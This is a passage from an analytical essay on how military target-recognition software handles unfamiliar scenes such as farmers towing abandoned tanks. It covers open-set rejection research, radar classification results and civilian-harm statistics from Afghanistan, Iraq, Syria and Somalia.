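That work compares the methods on everyday photographs. The "similar" unknowns come from collections that researchers chose because they are hard to distinguish from the known classes. The "very different" unknowns include plants and close-ups of surfaces.

| Method | Similar: FPR95 | Similar: AUROC | Very different: FPR95 | Very different: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
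| MCM | 79% | 60% | 69% | 85% |
| NegLabel | 69% | 75% | 24% | 95% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 68% | 77% | 17% | 96% |
| New method (2026) | 53% | 86% | 13% | 98% |

Whichever definition of FPR95 applies, errors on unknown objects very different from the known classes have fallen by about four fifths, while errors on similar ones have fallen by only a third. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) found an even wider gap when the known classes came from a standard collection of small photographs. The error rate was 0.01 per cent for handwritten digits but 60 per cent for photographs from a related collection.

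Most civilian machines near a front belong with the similar unknowns. A harvester, like the tanks, carriers and trucks a network is trained to recognize, is a large vehicle in a field. The impressive results for digits and surfaces are therefore weak evidence of how often software would reject such a machine.

Stronger networks are not necessarily better at rejecting unfamiliar objects. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and showed it 50 others. They looked only at unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave at least 90 per cent confidence, since people are least likely to review those. A confidence threshold accepted 48 per cent of them as known types with an older network and 87 per cent with a stronger one. The stronger network identified far more of the known aircraft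 correctly, but it also gave higher confidence to everything, including the types it was not trained on.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the picture fits the class that the classifier proposes. Their method checks whether the picture lies close to training examples of that class, whether another class fits almost as well, and whether the nearest examples all have the same label. A bad result on any of these checks raises the risk of rejection. The method also checks whether the picture fits the known data as a whole. It accepted only 7 per cent of the high-confidence unknown aircraft, but it also rejected 70 per cent of the known ones. On birds, it accepted 20 per cent of the high-confidence unknowns and rejected 41 per cent of the known species. It did better than the older methods when they rejected equally many known objects, so the improvement did not come only from rejecting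 more. But an army whose system rejected seven of every ten targets would probably loosen the setting, and much of the resulting danger would fall on the harvester driver.

### Results on radar and satellite images

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested rejection on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They removed one type from the training data, trained a classifier on the other two and checked whether an unfamiliarity score would single out the missing type. The score was the distance from each image to the nearest class average in the network's internal features. The best AUROC for each missing type was:

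| Missing type | Images with about 1.5-metre detail | Images with about 20-metre detail |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 60% | 58% |
| Fishing boat | 66% | 83% |
| Tanker | 88% | 48% |

The same score separated tankers well in one image collection but did no better than guessing in the other. Sharper images do not explain the difference, because fishing boats were easier to reject in the coarser collection. Each figure also comes from the best of six models, and an army could not know in advance which model would work best on an object that nobody had thought of.

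Gaps in radar training data can also make a network name the wrong vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of all 40 types at a radar angle of 15 degrees, but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. When it was shown the other ten types at 60 degrees, it labelled 89.5 per cent of the images as one of the 30, compared with about 75 per cent expected from guessing. The network had apparently learned to treat any vehicle seen from 60 degrees as one of those 30 types.

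This test differs from showing the network a wholly new object, because the network had seen the ten types from another angle and could not answer "unknown". It still shows that a partly filled library can do harm, since the network named 9 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests a rule that does not require a better network. A radar's operators know the angle of each image, so the software can compare that angle with those in the library and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

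Success in rejecting unfamiliar objects in one kind of picture also does not reliably predict success in another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) applied MCM's scoring with three vision-language models. When the known classes were breeds of pet, the models' error rates on one collection of unknown photographs were 9, 4 and 2 per cent. When the known classes were types of land in satellite pictures, all three rates on the same photographs were about 99 per cent. One correction reduced them to between 23 and 67 per cent, but it made some results on other collections worse. An army would need to test rejection on images from its own sensor.

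### Why a towed tank gets through

Suppose a detector crops the T-80 at Slatyne from the frame and passes it to a classifier with an "unknown" option. The crop shows a tank, so the raw score for "tank" is high, the energy is low and the distance from a typical tank is small. Every method described above correctly accepts it. The tractor is just as familiar if the library has a class for it. Only the combination of the two is new, and the software misses it because it scores each object separately.

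Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two ways in which data can differ from the training set. In a covariate shift, the object looks different but keeps its label, like a dog in a raincoat. In a semantic shift, the same appearance calls for a different label, for instance when a fox appears among the dogs. A tank under an anti-drone cage is a covariate shift because it is still a tank, while a harvester that resembles a military vehicle is a semantic shift. Software that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject both, so an army facing caged tanks has a reason to make its software less cautious.

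If the software only has to label the object as a tank, a towed tank involves neither kind of shift. A shift appears only if the software must decide what may be attacked, because the correct answer for the same picture of a T-80 is then different from the one in training.

Engineers could also score how unusual a combination of objects is. If tanks and tractors each appear independently in one frame in 100, they should appear together in one frame in 10,000, and the software could flag such frames for a person to review. That might catch the farmer at Slatyne, but it would also flag an army recovery crew with a borrowed tractor. It would miss evacuees under the canvas cover of an army truck, because an army truck on a road is a common combination.

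### More pictures, from more places

Military training data are growing fast. Ukraine's shared store, for example, holds more than 5 million drone videos, so it can include many examples of even uncommon objects. If one video in 1,000 shows a farm machine, the store has about 5,000 such videos, probably enough to train a class, but if only one in a million shows a tow, it has about five, which is probably too few.

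People also have to label the pictures, and methods that save labelling work can make the imbalance worse. In *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, Lyu and Beksi (2026) use energy to choose which pictures people should label. Their software filters out objects that probably belong to unknown classes, so that people label only the classes of interest. That is sensible for most purposes, but an army that used it to find tanks would leave the tractors and buses unlabelled. The army could instead reverse the filter and send people the unfamiliar vehicles first.

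Labels for a person's status are harder to get than labels for objects. A strike video may show a truck and an explosion without showing who was in the cab. A reliable label often requires an investigation on the ground, like the one that found water in Zemari Ahmadi's containers in Kabul.

A shared archive can also mislead an army that fights elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a weapon tuned and tested in one region may do worse in others, even in surroundings that were in its training data. They did not test this, but Shaya measured a related effect. A network trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil identified 97 per cent of new images from those places, but only 23 per cent of images from a factory, a city and woodland. Hiding the background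 raised the lower figure to 31 per cent, so this network, like those trained on MSTAR, had learned to rely partly on the ground. A model first trained on about 180,000 other radar images did no better, at 17 per cent.

When Shaya kept the number of training pictures constant, adding more viewing angles did not raise accuracy at a new angle. Accuracy depended on how close the new angle was to the nearest one in the training pictures. This suggests that pictures taken at a drone's actual height and in its actual surroundings are more useful than a broad mixture, though a much larger collection might give a different result.

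Computer-generated scenes could fill some gaps. Engineers can render a tractor towing a T-80 from any height and in any weather, and they know the correct description because they wrote it. But Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones. Other researchers train classifiers to reject unknown objects by generating artificial ones, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these may not resemble the real unknowns. Rendered scenes, like a class library, are also limited to what somebody has thought to include.

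### Classes for protected emblems

Designers can also add classes for things that the software should spare. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) proposes this for the red cross, red crescent and red crystal and for the logos of aid organisations. It says that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and that the emblems appear to be missing from training sets. It recommends pass-or-fail tests that an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that each system had passed tests for local aid groups and civilian conditions.

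The article opens with four strikes, but official accounts do not show that AI caused any of them:

- **Kabul, August 2021.** Just Security suggests that an algorithm may have matched the loading of water jugs to a pattern for car bombs, but concedes that nobody can know how the target was selected. It calls confirmation bias a common problem with AI. The Air Force inspector general applied the term to the people involved.
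- **Southern Lebanon, November 2023.** An Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after the family had loaded water into a car. The article makes the same suggestion and the same concession, and offers no evidence that an algorithm took part.
- **Gaza, April 2024.** Israeli forces struck a marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. The Israeli military's inquiry blamed mistaken identification, poor decisions and breaches of procedure. It also said that the drone crew could not see the charity's logos at night.
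- **Minab, Iran, February 2026.** An American missile hit a girls' school. The article says that AI's part in this is unclear. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, which relies on *The New York Times*, internal US investigations suggest that outdated data had led people to take the school for a military base. The internal report calls this a human error and denies that the technology caused it.

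Völkerrechtsblog counters that human error and AI are hard to separate when software shapes what people see. That is a fair reason to ask for more disclosure, but it does not show that software failed to recognise an emblem. Of the four strikes, the one in Gaza is where an emblem class might have helped most, but only if the logos were visible to the camera.

Better markings could make such a class more useful. *A next generation protective emblem* describes flags and patches visible to infrared devices, and lights, radio signals, radar beacons and satellite positions that a protected site or vehicle can transmit. Just Security calls the existing proposals for a new emblem too technically demanding for wide use soon and recommends starting with the emblems that already exist. A pass-or-fail test for existing emblems would take few resources and be worth having even if no past strike proves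 the need for it.

Few people in the scenes discussed here could benefit from software that recognises protective emblems. The law reserves the red cross and its equivalents mainly for medical services, so a farmer on a tractor or a family in an army truck may not use them. Software could also learn the civil defence sign, a blue triangle on orange, but this would cover only some evacuations and not a volunteer with a private van. Teaching software to recognise classes of ordinary civilian vehicles would protect more people. ATRNet-STAR supplies many of the radar images that MSTAR lacked, although the drop to 23 per cent in new surroundings was found with the same collection.

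### Describing the scene in words

Larger vision-language models can write an answer instead of choosing from a list. Such a model could report that a tractor is towing a tank even if nobody had defined a class for either vehicle or for towing. It could also report people sitting on the tank, or one of them carrying a child. This is the only one of the three remedies that deals directly with relations between objects.

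A useful model has to get the direction of the relation right. In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues built a test for this called Winoground. It uses pairs of pictures whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a light bulb and a light bulb surrounding plants. None of the models of that time did much better than chance. Those models are now very old, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do, but the method would work well for testing whether a model can distinguish "tractor tows tank" from "tank tows tractor".

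Models have also done worse on unusual images. In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87 per cent on ordinary images, 75 per cent on unusual ones and 59 per cent on the hardest unusual ones. Scores depended heavily on the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised a Gemini model's score on the hardest images from 57 to 69 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary images from 87 to 71. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The results show why an army should test unusual scenes separately, but not how well a model of late 2026 would do.

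*OSDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined two models to interpret aerial and satellite pictures. The first outlined each region without naming it, and the second named and described the regions. A military version could outline every object first, including those outside the class library, so that the unlisted bus beside the tank is not left out. The experiment covered types of land, such as cropland and water, not vehicles. *OSDA* also warns that vision-language models often force unknown things into whatever list of names the user supplies.

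Before a mission, a language model could add to that list hundreds of things that might look like a tank from the air, such as drilling rigs and fairground rides. The software could then use these names as NegLabel uses its 10,000 extra names. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) goes further by using a conversation of several rounds with a model that also accepts images. In its tests, this method rejected unknown images better than an energy score did.

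No public test appears to measure whether vision-language models can tell civilians from combatants. Such a test would be hard to build because the testers would need pictures of people whose status somebody had established independently of the picture. Pictures of uniformed soldiers and street shoppers would be easy to find, but they would only test whether the model recognises uniforms.

### Small pictures and small computers

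A model can receive much less detail than the camera recorded. The tests reported in the table of rejection methods shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. If software shrank the full width of a 4K frame covering 190 metres to 224 pixels, each pixel would cover about 85 centimetres and a four-metre tractor would be less than five pixels long.

Cropping the frame preserves detail but can cut out the relation between objects. At 5 centimetres per pixel, a 224-pixel square covers about 11 metres. If the software centres the square on a tank 7 metres long, only 2 metres remain at each end, and a tractor towing it on a 5-metre cable falls outside the picture. The model would describe a tank on a road, which is correct but misses the towing. Many newer models accept larger pictures. A system can also show the model the whole frame first and then enlarge groups of nearby vehicles, but its designers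 would have to know that the space between the vehicles matters.

A drone's computer limits the choice of model. The models that described land in *OSDA* have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes. That fits on some versions of the Nvidia Jetson Orin, the type of computer in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. Speed is a greater problem. The computer normally has to read the whole model from memory to write each word or part of a word. If it reads 70 gigabytes a second, it can write at most about 20 of these a second, so a description made up of 30 takes at least a second and a half. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in that time.

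That is fast enough for a drone that circles while it searches, but slow for one diving at a target. A yes-or-no answer to "Is another vehicle towing this one?" would be much quicker because it needs only one word. The drone could instead send its pictures to a larger model on the ground, but jamming can cut the link, which is one of the main reasons armies put recognition software on drones.

### From a correct description to a judgment of status

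Suppose a fast, accurate model outputs this description: "A blue tractor is towing a tank along a dirt road. The driver is wearing a jacket and a cap." The description does not answer the legal questions about the tank and the driver. A larger model may have learned that Ukrainian farmers towed Russian tanks in 2022 and could include this as a likely explanation. That would help an analyst who had never heard of the tows, but it would not establish who is driving this tractor.

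The wording of a question can hide a model's uncertainty. The prompt "Is the driver a civilian or a combatant?" turns the model into a closed-set classifier with two classes, and it may choose one based on the driver's jacket alone. A better prompt would request a description of what is visible, the facts that would change the legal assessment, and which of those facts the picture cannot establish. Engineers could measure whether the model responds that it cannot tell, much as they measure whether a classifier outputs "unknown".

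A description can also persuade people more than it should. Just Security recommends that live operators review targets against qualitative criteria, because numbers can create false confidence. A sentence like "armed men are loading a vehicle" looks qualitative, but a network generates it just as it generates a score of 83 per cent. Readers may doubt the sentence less than the score because it contains no number.

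The safest way to use the model's scene descriptions follows from the presumption of civilian status. If a description includes a child on a truck, a cable between two vehicles, or a farm machine where the classifier found a tank, the system can withhold its recommendation until someone has checked. A description with no such detail should not count as permission to attack, because the child may be under the canvas and the cable may be too thin to see. Under this rule, a mistaken description usually leads to a delay or a missed target, and the attacker knows no less about the people below than before.

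## How often such scenes occur and how often they are misread

How much an army loses by holding fire in doubtful scenes, and how many civilians it spares, depends on how common such scenes are and how often observers misread them. Neither number is the same as the share of all civilian harm that misreadings cause. A simple product connects them:

wrong attacks = scenes met × share misread × share of misreadings that lead to an attack

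Suppose a system meets 50 tows and misreads 80 per cent of them, and half of those misreadings lead to an attack. That makes 20 wrong attacks. If the system also meets 100,000 civilian cars and vans and misreads one in 1,000, and half of those 100 misreadings lead to an attack, that makes another 50. Cars and vans then account for most of the wrong attacks, even though the system misreads a far smaller share of them.

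Nobody has measured all of these terms for any of the scenes. Most existing figures come from strikes by human crews, and a few from landmines. One set of casualty counts compares Somalia before and after Maven was introduced there.

### Counting the tows

Nobody appears to have counted the Ukrainian tows. The clips can't replace a count, since some are fakes, several may show the same vehicle, and many tows had no camera nearby.

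Totals of lost Russian equipment give a rough upper limit on how much of it farmers towed away. Oryx, a group of volunteers that lists only losses visible in photographs or video, had recorded nearly 3,000 Russian vehicles and heavy weapons as captured by early 2024, and several hundred more as abandoned. Soldiers drove or towed away many of these. The totals may also leave out some that farmers towed, because nobody photographed them.

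Even at the upper bound, tows were rare. If civilians had towed 3,000 vehicles for an hour each over about 17,500 hours, an average of 0.17 tows would have been under way at any moment in all of Ukraine, and most of the time there would have been none. The real figure is surely much lower, though tows were concentrated in the spring of 2022 and again that September.

A drone hunting armour in Ukraine ignores nearly all traffic and concentrates on the few things that resemble tanks. If ten tanks are moving behind a retreating front on a given day and farmers are towing two of them, tows make up a tiny fraction of the road traffic but a fifth of the moving tanks. An army that measures how common tows are per hour of video will therefore underestimate their share of the drone's possible targets.

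Even less information is available about the other scenes. For example, the monthly total of Ukrainian robot missions is public, but not the number that carried civilians.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody can count the kinds of scene that have not yet occurred. Statisticians can, however, estimate how often they will turn up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, a colleague in wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is

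chance that the next scene is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / scenes logged

Suppose an army has logged 10,000 scenes, and 120 kinds of scene appear in the log only once. The chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is then about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 per cent.

To see why, we can remove one scene from the log and check whether the other 9,999 include another of its kind. If they don't, that scene would have surprised someone who knew only the rest of the log. Repeating this for every scene gives 120 surprises, one for each kind that appears once. A scene would therefore have surprised someone with almost the same amount of experience 1.2% of the time.

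At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a drone that passes 100 scenes on a mission has about a 70 per cent chance of meeting at least one of a kind absent from the log. A fleet that passes 10,000 scenes in a day would meet about 120 such scenes. The estimate does not cover what they will be or whether the software will misread them. Some will be harmless, such as a fairground ride that the software ignores.

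The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If the log treats a towed tank, a towed missile launcher and a towed mine-clearer as three kinds, each may appear once and add to the 120. If the log groups them as "tractor tows military vehicle", the same scenes add nothing. It would be sensible to group scenes that would cause the same software mistake, though that requires some idea of what the mistakes are.

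A more serious problem is that the method assumes scenes are drawn independently and from the same mix, and neither is true in a war. Scenes come in clusters, and several drones may film the same tow. If the army accidentally entered its whole log twice, no kind of scene would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero although nothing on the ground had changed.

The mix of scenes also changes over time. A log of 10,000 scenes from the Kharkiv region in January 2022 would have contained no abandoned Russian tanks, and so nothing to suggest that farmers would be towing them in March. Later the front moved, the harvest began, soldiers put cages on tanks and volunteers put jammers on vans. The 1.2 per cent figure is therefore a forecast only for days like those in the log.

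An army can at least check whether the forecast still holds. If the first nine weeks of a log contain 9,000 scenes and 108 kinds that appear once, about 1.2 per cent of the next 1,000 scenes, or 12, should be of new kinds. If 40 are, the mix of scenes has changed, and tests based on the old scenes will give overly optimistic results.

### Why the misreading rate is missing

The rate at which observers misread a kind of scene is the number of misreadings divided by all the times they met it, including the times they read it correctly. Military records preserve the errors much better than the correct readings. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a CNA study, describes a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew had time to move to another angle, saw that the two were children and did not fire.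 Since nobody died, a file of civilian casualties would not include the case. CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, but its analysts cannot learn from those incidents alone how many crews looked again and held their fire.

CNA did track a related figure, the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 its analysts saw this share rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan and alerted the NATO-led headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the share fell again. Earlier changes based on CNA's analysis had reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. Data also showed that civilian harm rose overall after forces stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints. They had stopped because a few shots had hurt civilians, but this left soldiers with fewer ways to warn drivers.

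The harm rate per strike does not measure how often crews misread a scene, because it counts people the crew never saw and excludes ambiguous scenes that did not end in a strike.

Recognition software could supply the missing denominator for the rate of misreading, because it can store its output for every scene, attacked or not. Analysts could then check a random sample, but they would still have to find out whether the people and objects in each scene were civilian or military. That is fairly easy in a training area but very hard in enemy territory.

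### Half, 4 per cent or 17 per cent

Published figures for the third quantity, the share of harm, differ widely. In 2018 Lewis wrote that misidentification was the reason for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. The military had assumed that it was hitting real targets and harming people nearby. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, its attempts between 2006 and 2008 to reduce the harm failed because they rested on this assumption.

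The Pentagon's own records for Iraq and Syria give a far lower figure. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a *New York Times* investigation, found misidentification in only 4 per cent of the cases in those records. At the places the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

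| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Civilian casualties from US operations in Afghanistan | About half |
| Lewis and Ilachinski | Incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan | About half |
| Pentagon records, in Khan | Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that the military accepted had harmed civilians | 4% |
| Visits by *The New York Times*, in Khan | Incidents at the sites visited | 17% |
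| The same visits | Deaths and injuries at those sites | Nearly a third |

Part of the gap exists because the Afghan figures cover ground operations as well as airstrikes, while the Iraq and Syria records cover only airstrikes. At Afghan checkpoints, most of the harm came from soldiers who misread drivers' behavior.

The larger problem is how the cases behind the Pentagon's 4 per cent figure were selected. The military had at least 2,866 assessments of possible civilian harm from strikes between September 2014 and January 2018, and the newspaper obtained 1,311 of them. In 216 of these, the military had concluded that civilian casualties were more likely than not, and 4 per cent of 216 is about nine cases.

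Misidentifications are among the errors least likely to reach that group of 216. In more than half of the accepted cases, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the crew fired, and the video showed them because the camera was already pointing there. When a crew mistakes a family for fighters, the video shows a hit on the intended target, and the military records the dead as enemies. Finding the mistake requires asking people at the site, but the military interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. In a footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, Lewis and a colleague warned that with few troops on the ground, "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications" was to be expected.

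Hathaway and Khan, who analysed the same records, also think their approach probably undercounts mistakes, since it relies on the cases the military accepted. If just 5 per cent of the 1,095 rejected reports were misidentifications, that would add about 55 cases to the nine. The share would then be 64 out of 271, or 24 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure also has weaknesses. The reporters visited the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen others, but found both the exact location and survivors for only 35 of the accepted cases. If the percentage refers to those 35, it represents six incidents. Sampling error alone then means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 33 per cent, and the reporters did not choose the sites at random.

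The share of casualties depends even more on a few large strikes. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar, in northern Syria. The military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Villagers told Khan that there had been no fighters near the houses, and the newspaper documented more than 120 dead. The military's account implies that the civilians were harmed near a real target, but if the villagers are right, the target was misidentified. Khan discusses the strike as a failure to detect civilians, a category that accounts for nearly three quarters of the casualties at the visited sites. That share and the "nearly a third" for misidentification add up to more than 100 per cent, so the categories must overlap.

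There is also no standard correction for undercounting. The American-led coalition acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians in its campaign against Islamic State, whereas Airwars estimates at least 8,300. The gap varies by place. In another report, Airwars found that the United States had acknowledged more than a third of the alleged civilian casualties in the battle of Mosul but only 3 per cent of even the lowest estimates for Deir Ezzor in Syria.

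Together, the figures suggest that 4 per cent is much too low, but they do not show that "half" applies outside Afghanistan. "Half" also does not measure how much harm comes from the scenes described here, because CNA's category combines two kinds of error. In one, soldiers misperceive civilians because of how they look or behave, as with the girls and their sickles. In the other, soldiers attach correct information about a real enemy to the wrong people, for instance after losing track of a car. Better recognition of spades and tractors would help only with the first kind.

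Some of these scenes would also fall outside the category. If an attacker hits an army truck without knowing evacuees are under the canvas, CNA would count their deaths as collateral damage, because the truck was a real target. The same goes for a farmer who dies beside a towed tank that the attacker could lawfully strike.

Deliberate attacks do not belong in any of these shares. CNA's framework covers only accidental harm, and the drone attacks in Kherson that a UN commission found to be deliberate were not errors of recognition. If half of 100 accidental incidents were misidentifications, adding 100 deliberate attacks to the total would cut the share to a quarter, even though nobody had become better at telling civilians from soldiers.

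### What anti-vehicle mines show

None of these records involve a weapon that selected its own target. The longest record of such weapons comes from mines, whose target profile is weight alone. The TM-62, a Soviet-designed anti-vehicle mine common in Ukraine, goes off under a load of roughly 150 to 550 kilograms. A five-tonne tractor puts an average of more than a tonne on each wheel, so it fits the profile as well as an armoured carrier does.

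In 2023, Mykola Dubyna's tractor hit an anti-tank mine, as have the tractors of many other Ukrainian farmers. Calculating the rate of such explosions would require a count of both the explosions and the times farmers crossed their fields safely.

Worldwide figures give a better picture of who gets hurt. *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84 per cent of those whose status was known. The total includes casualties from anti-personnel mines and unexploded shells. In the mid-2010s, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a demining centre in Geneva tracked casualties from anti-vehicle mines separately and found that roughly half or more were civilians.

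A tractor sets off a mine in much the same way wherever the mine lies, so the civilian share of its victims depends almost entirely on who drives over it. During the fighting that may be an army, but the mine may still be there years after the army has left, when farmers are working the land. Similarly, the same drone running the same software could hit few civilians as a share of its victims over a trench line, but a very high share over farmland 80 kilometres behind it.

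The comparison with mines exaggerates how long the danger lasts, because a drone's battery runs for hours at most. But it understates how far the danger reaches. A mine stays where someone put it, and people can mark the field, whereas a drone can search for matches in places where nobody has thought to warn people.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One recent study looks directly at civilian harm before and after an army introduced recognition software. Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and in November 2026 Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

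| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The growth in strikes explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike explains the other 19.

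The rise from one strike in seven (roughly nine of 64) to one in five (roughly 31 of 153) is weak evidence that the underlying rate changed. If the rate had stayed the same, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in four.

Any of several other changes around the same time could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven.

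According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so who collected the data, and how they counted, may have changed during the second period. The figures also cover all civilian harm, so they don't show how many of the 79 people died because a person or software mistook them for fighters.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, though the data don't show that Maven increased harm either. An assessment of Maven's effect shouldn't exclude the growth in strikes, because the software's purpose was to find more targets more quickly. If it did, more civilians would have died even if the rate of error per strike stayed the same.

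Official figures could not have shown the pattern. In early 2020, the US military's Africa Command still acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed on the same day. Yet The Intercept (2020) reported that the command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks by American or allied forces that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

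Repeating the comparison for the current campaign would be harder still, because Africa Command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). In the war with Iran, the head of Central Command told senators in May 2026 that there was one active civilian casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions", according to The Intercept (2026). That is 0.007 per cent, but it measures how often the military investigates, not how often it errs. The single case was the girls' school at Minab, where more than 150 people died. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a similar concentration of deaths in a few strikes in Yemen. A low rate of error per strike can therefore still mean many civilian deaths.

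### Human error as a benchmark

Some researchers cite human mistakes as an argument for using machines. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was therefore premature. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence when a frightened soldier might shoot. This argument is strong for cases like the one in Kunar, where soldiers fired on children in what they believed was self-defence.

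Lewis draws a more cautious conclusion from the same record. People misidentify even their own side, and friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003. Lewis would move decisions to earlier stages, when there is more time, instead of relying on a person at the trigger. Lewis would also judge autonomous weapons by the resulting harm as well as by whether they follow rules, and cites an early study in which self-driving cars were never at fault but were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, because they did not anticipate bad human driving.

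The human record is hard to use as a benchmark because "about half" is misidentification's share of the incidents that harmed civilians, which doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify targets. If soldiers made 10,000 decisions to attack, and 20 harmed civilians through misidentification while another 20 harmed civilians near real targets, misidentification would account for half of the incidents but only 0.2 per cent of the attacks. A machine that misidentified its target in 1 per cent of attacks would make this mistake five times as often, although "99 per cent accurate" sounds better than "wrong half the time". A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, including ones in which the right answer is to do nothing.

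It would also have to count how often each is used. If a machine halves the error rate but makes attacks so cheap that an army carries out four times as many, the number of mistaken attacks doubles.

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur independently or all together. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a failure in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of its type. Suppose 100 operators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading a tow. If all of them meet one, about five will probably get it wrong. Now suppose 100 drones run the same program, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the program misreads tows. The expected number of errors is again five, but the likely outcomes are zero or 100.

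The damage then depends on how long the failure goes on before someone can stop it. A person who must approve each attack can notice after the first mistake that something is wrong. An autonomous weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre therefore considers the human operator valuable as a fail-safe, even if the operator is no better than the weapon at recognising targets and the weapon works well under most conditions.

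Two things weaken the contrast. First, human errors are not really independent, because crews share intelligence, training and expectations. Near Djakovica, one crew passed its mistake to the next. Second, a fault shared by many machines can sometimes be fixed in all of them together. Waymo corrected its whole fleet within weeks, whereas an army can't change every soldier's judgement that quickly. But the army has to find out about a fault before it can fix it, and the casualty records give little reason for confidence that it will. Hathaway and Khan argue that states, and not only individuals, bear responsibility for preventing certain mistakes, which seems especially apt when the same program keeps making the same mistake.

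The law does not set a maximum error rate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which match its target profile. Wood argues that the possibility of hitting them does not make the weapon unlawful, because the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons. A particular use may be unlawful if the user should expect to hit civilians, but it may still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

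On this view, a commander needs to know how many bulldozers, harvesters and towed tanks are likely to be present where and when the weapon is used, and how many of them it would classify as targets. A worldwide accuracy figure would not provide either number.

Wood also expects a reliable weapon's wrong hits to be fairly predictable. This is true for construction vehicles, because someone can test the weapon against them in advance, but much less so for the 1.2 per cent of scenes that nobody has logged, or for a learned profile whose false matches do not look like tanks to a person. Wood describes distinction in wars between regular armies as largely a matter of recognising objects, since military equipment is often unmistakable. Yet the farmers of 2022 were towing unmistakable military equipment during such a war.

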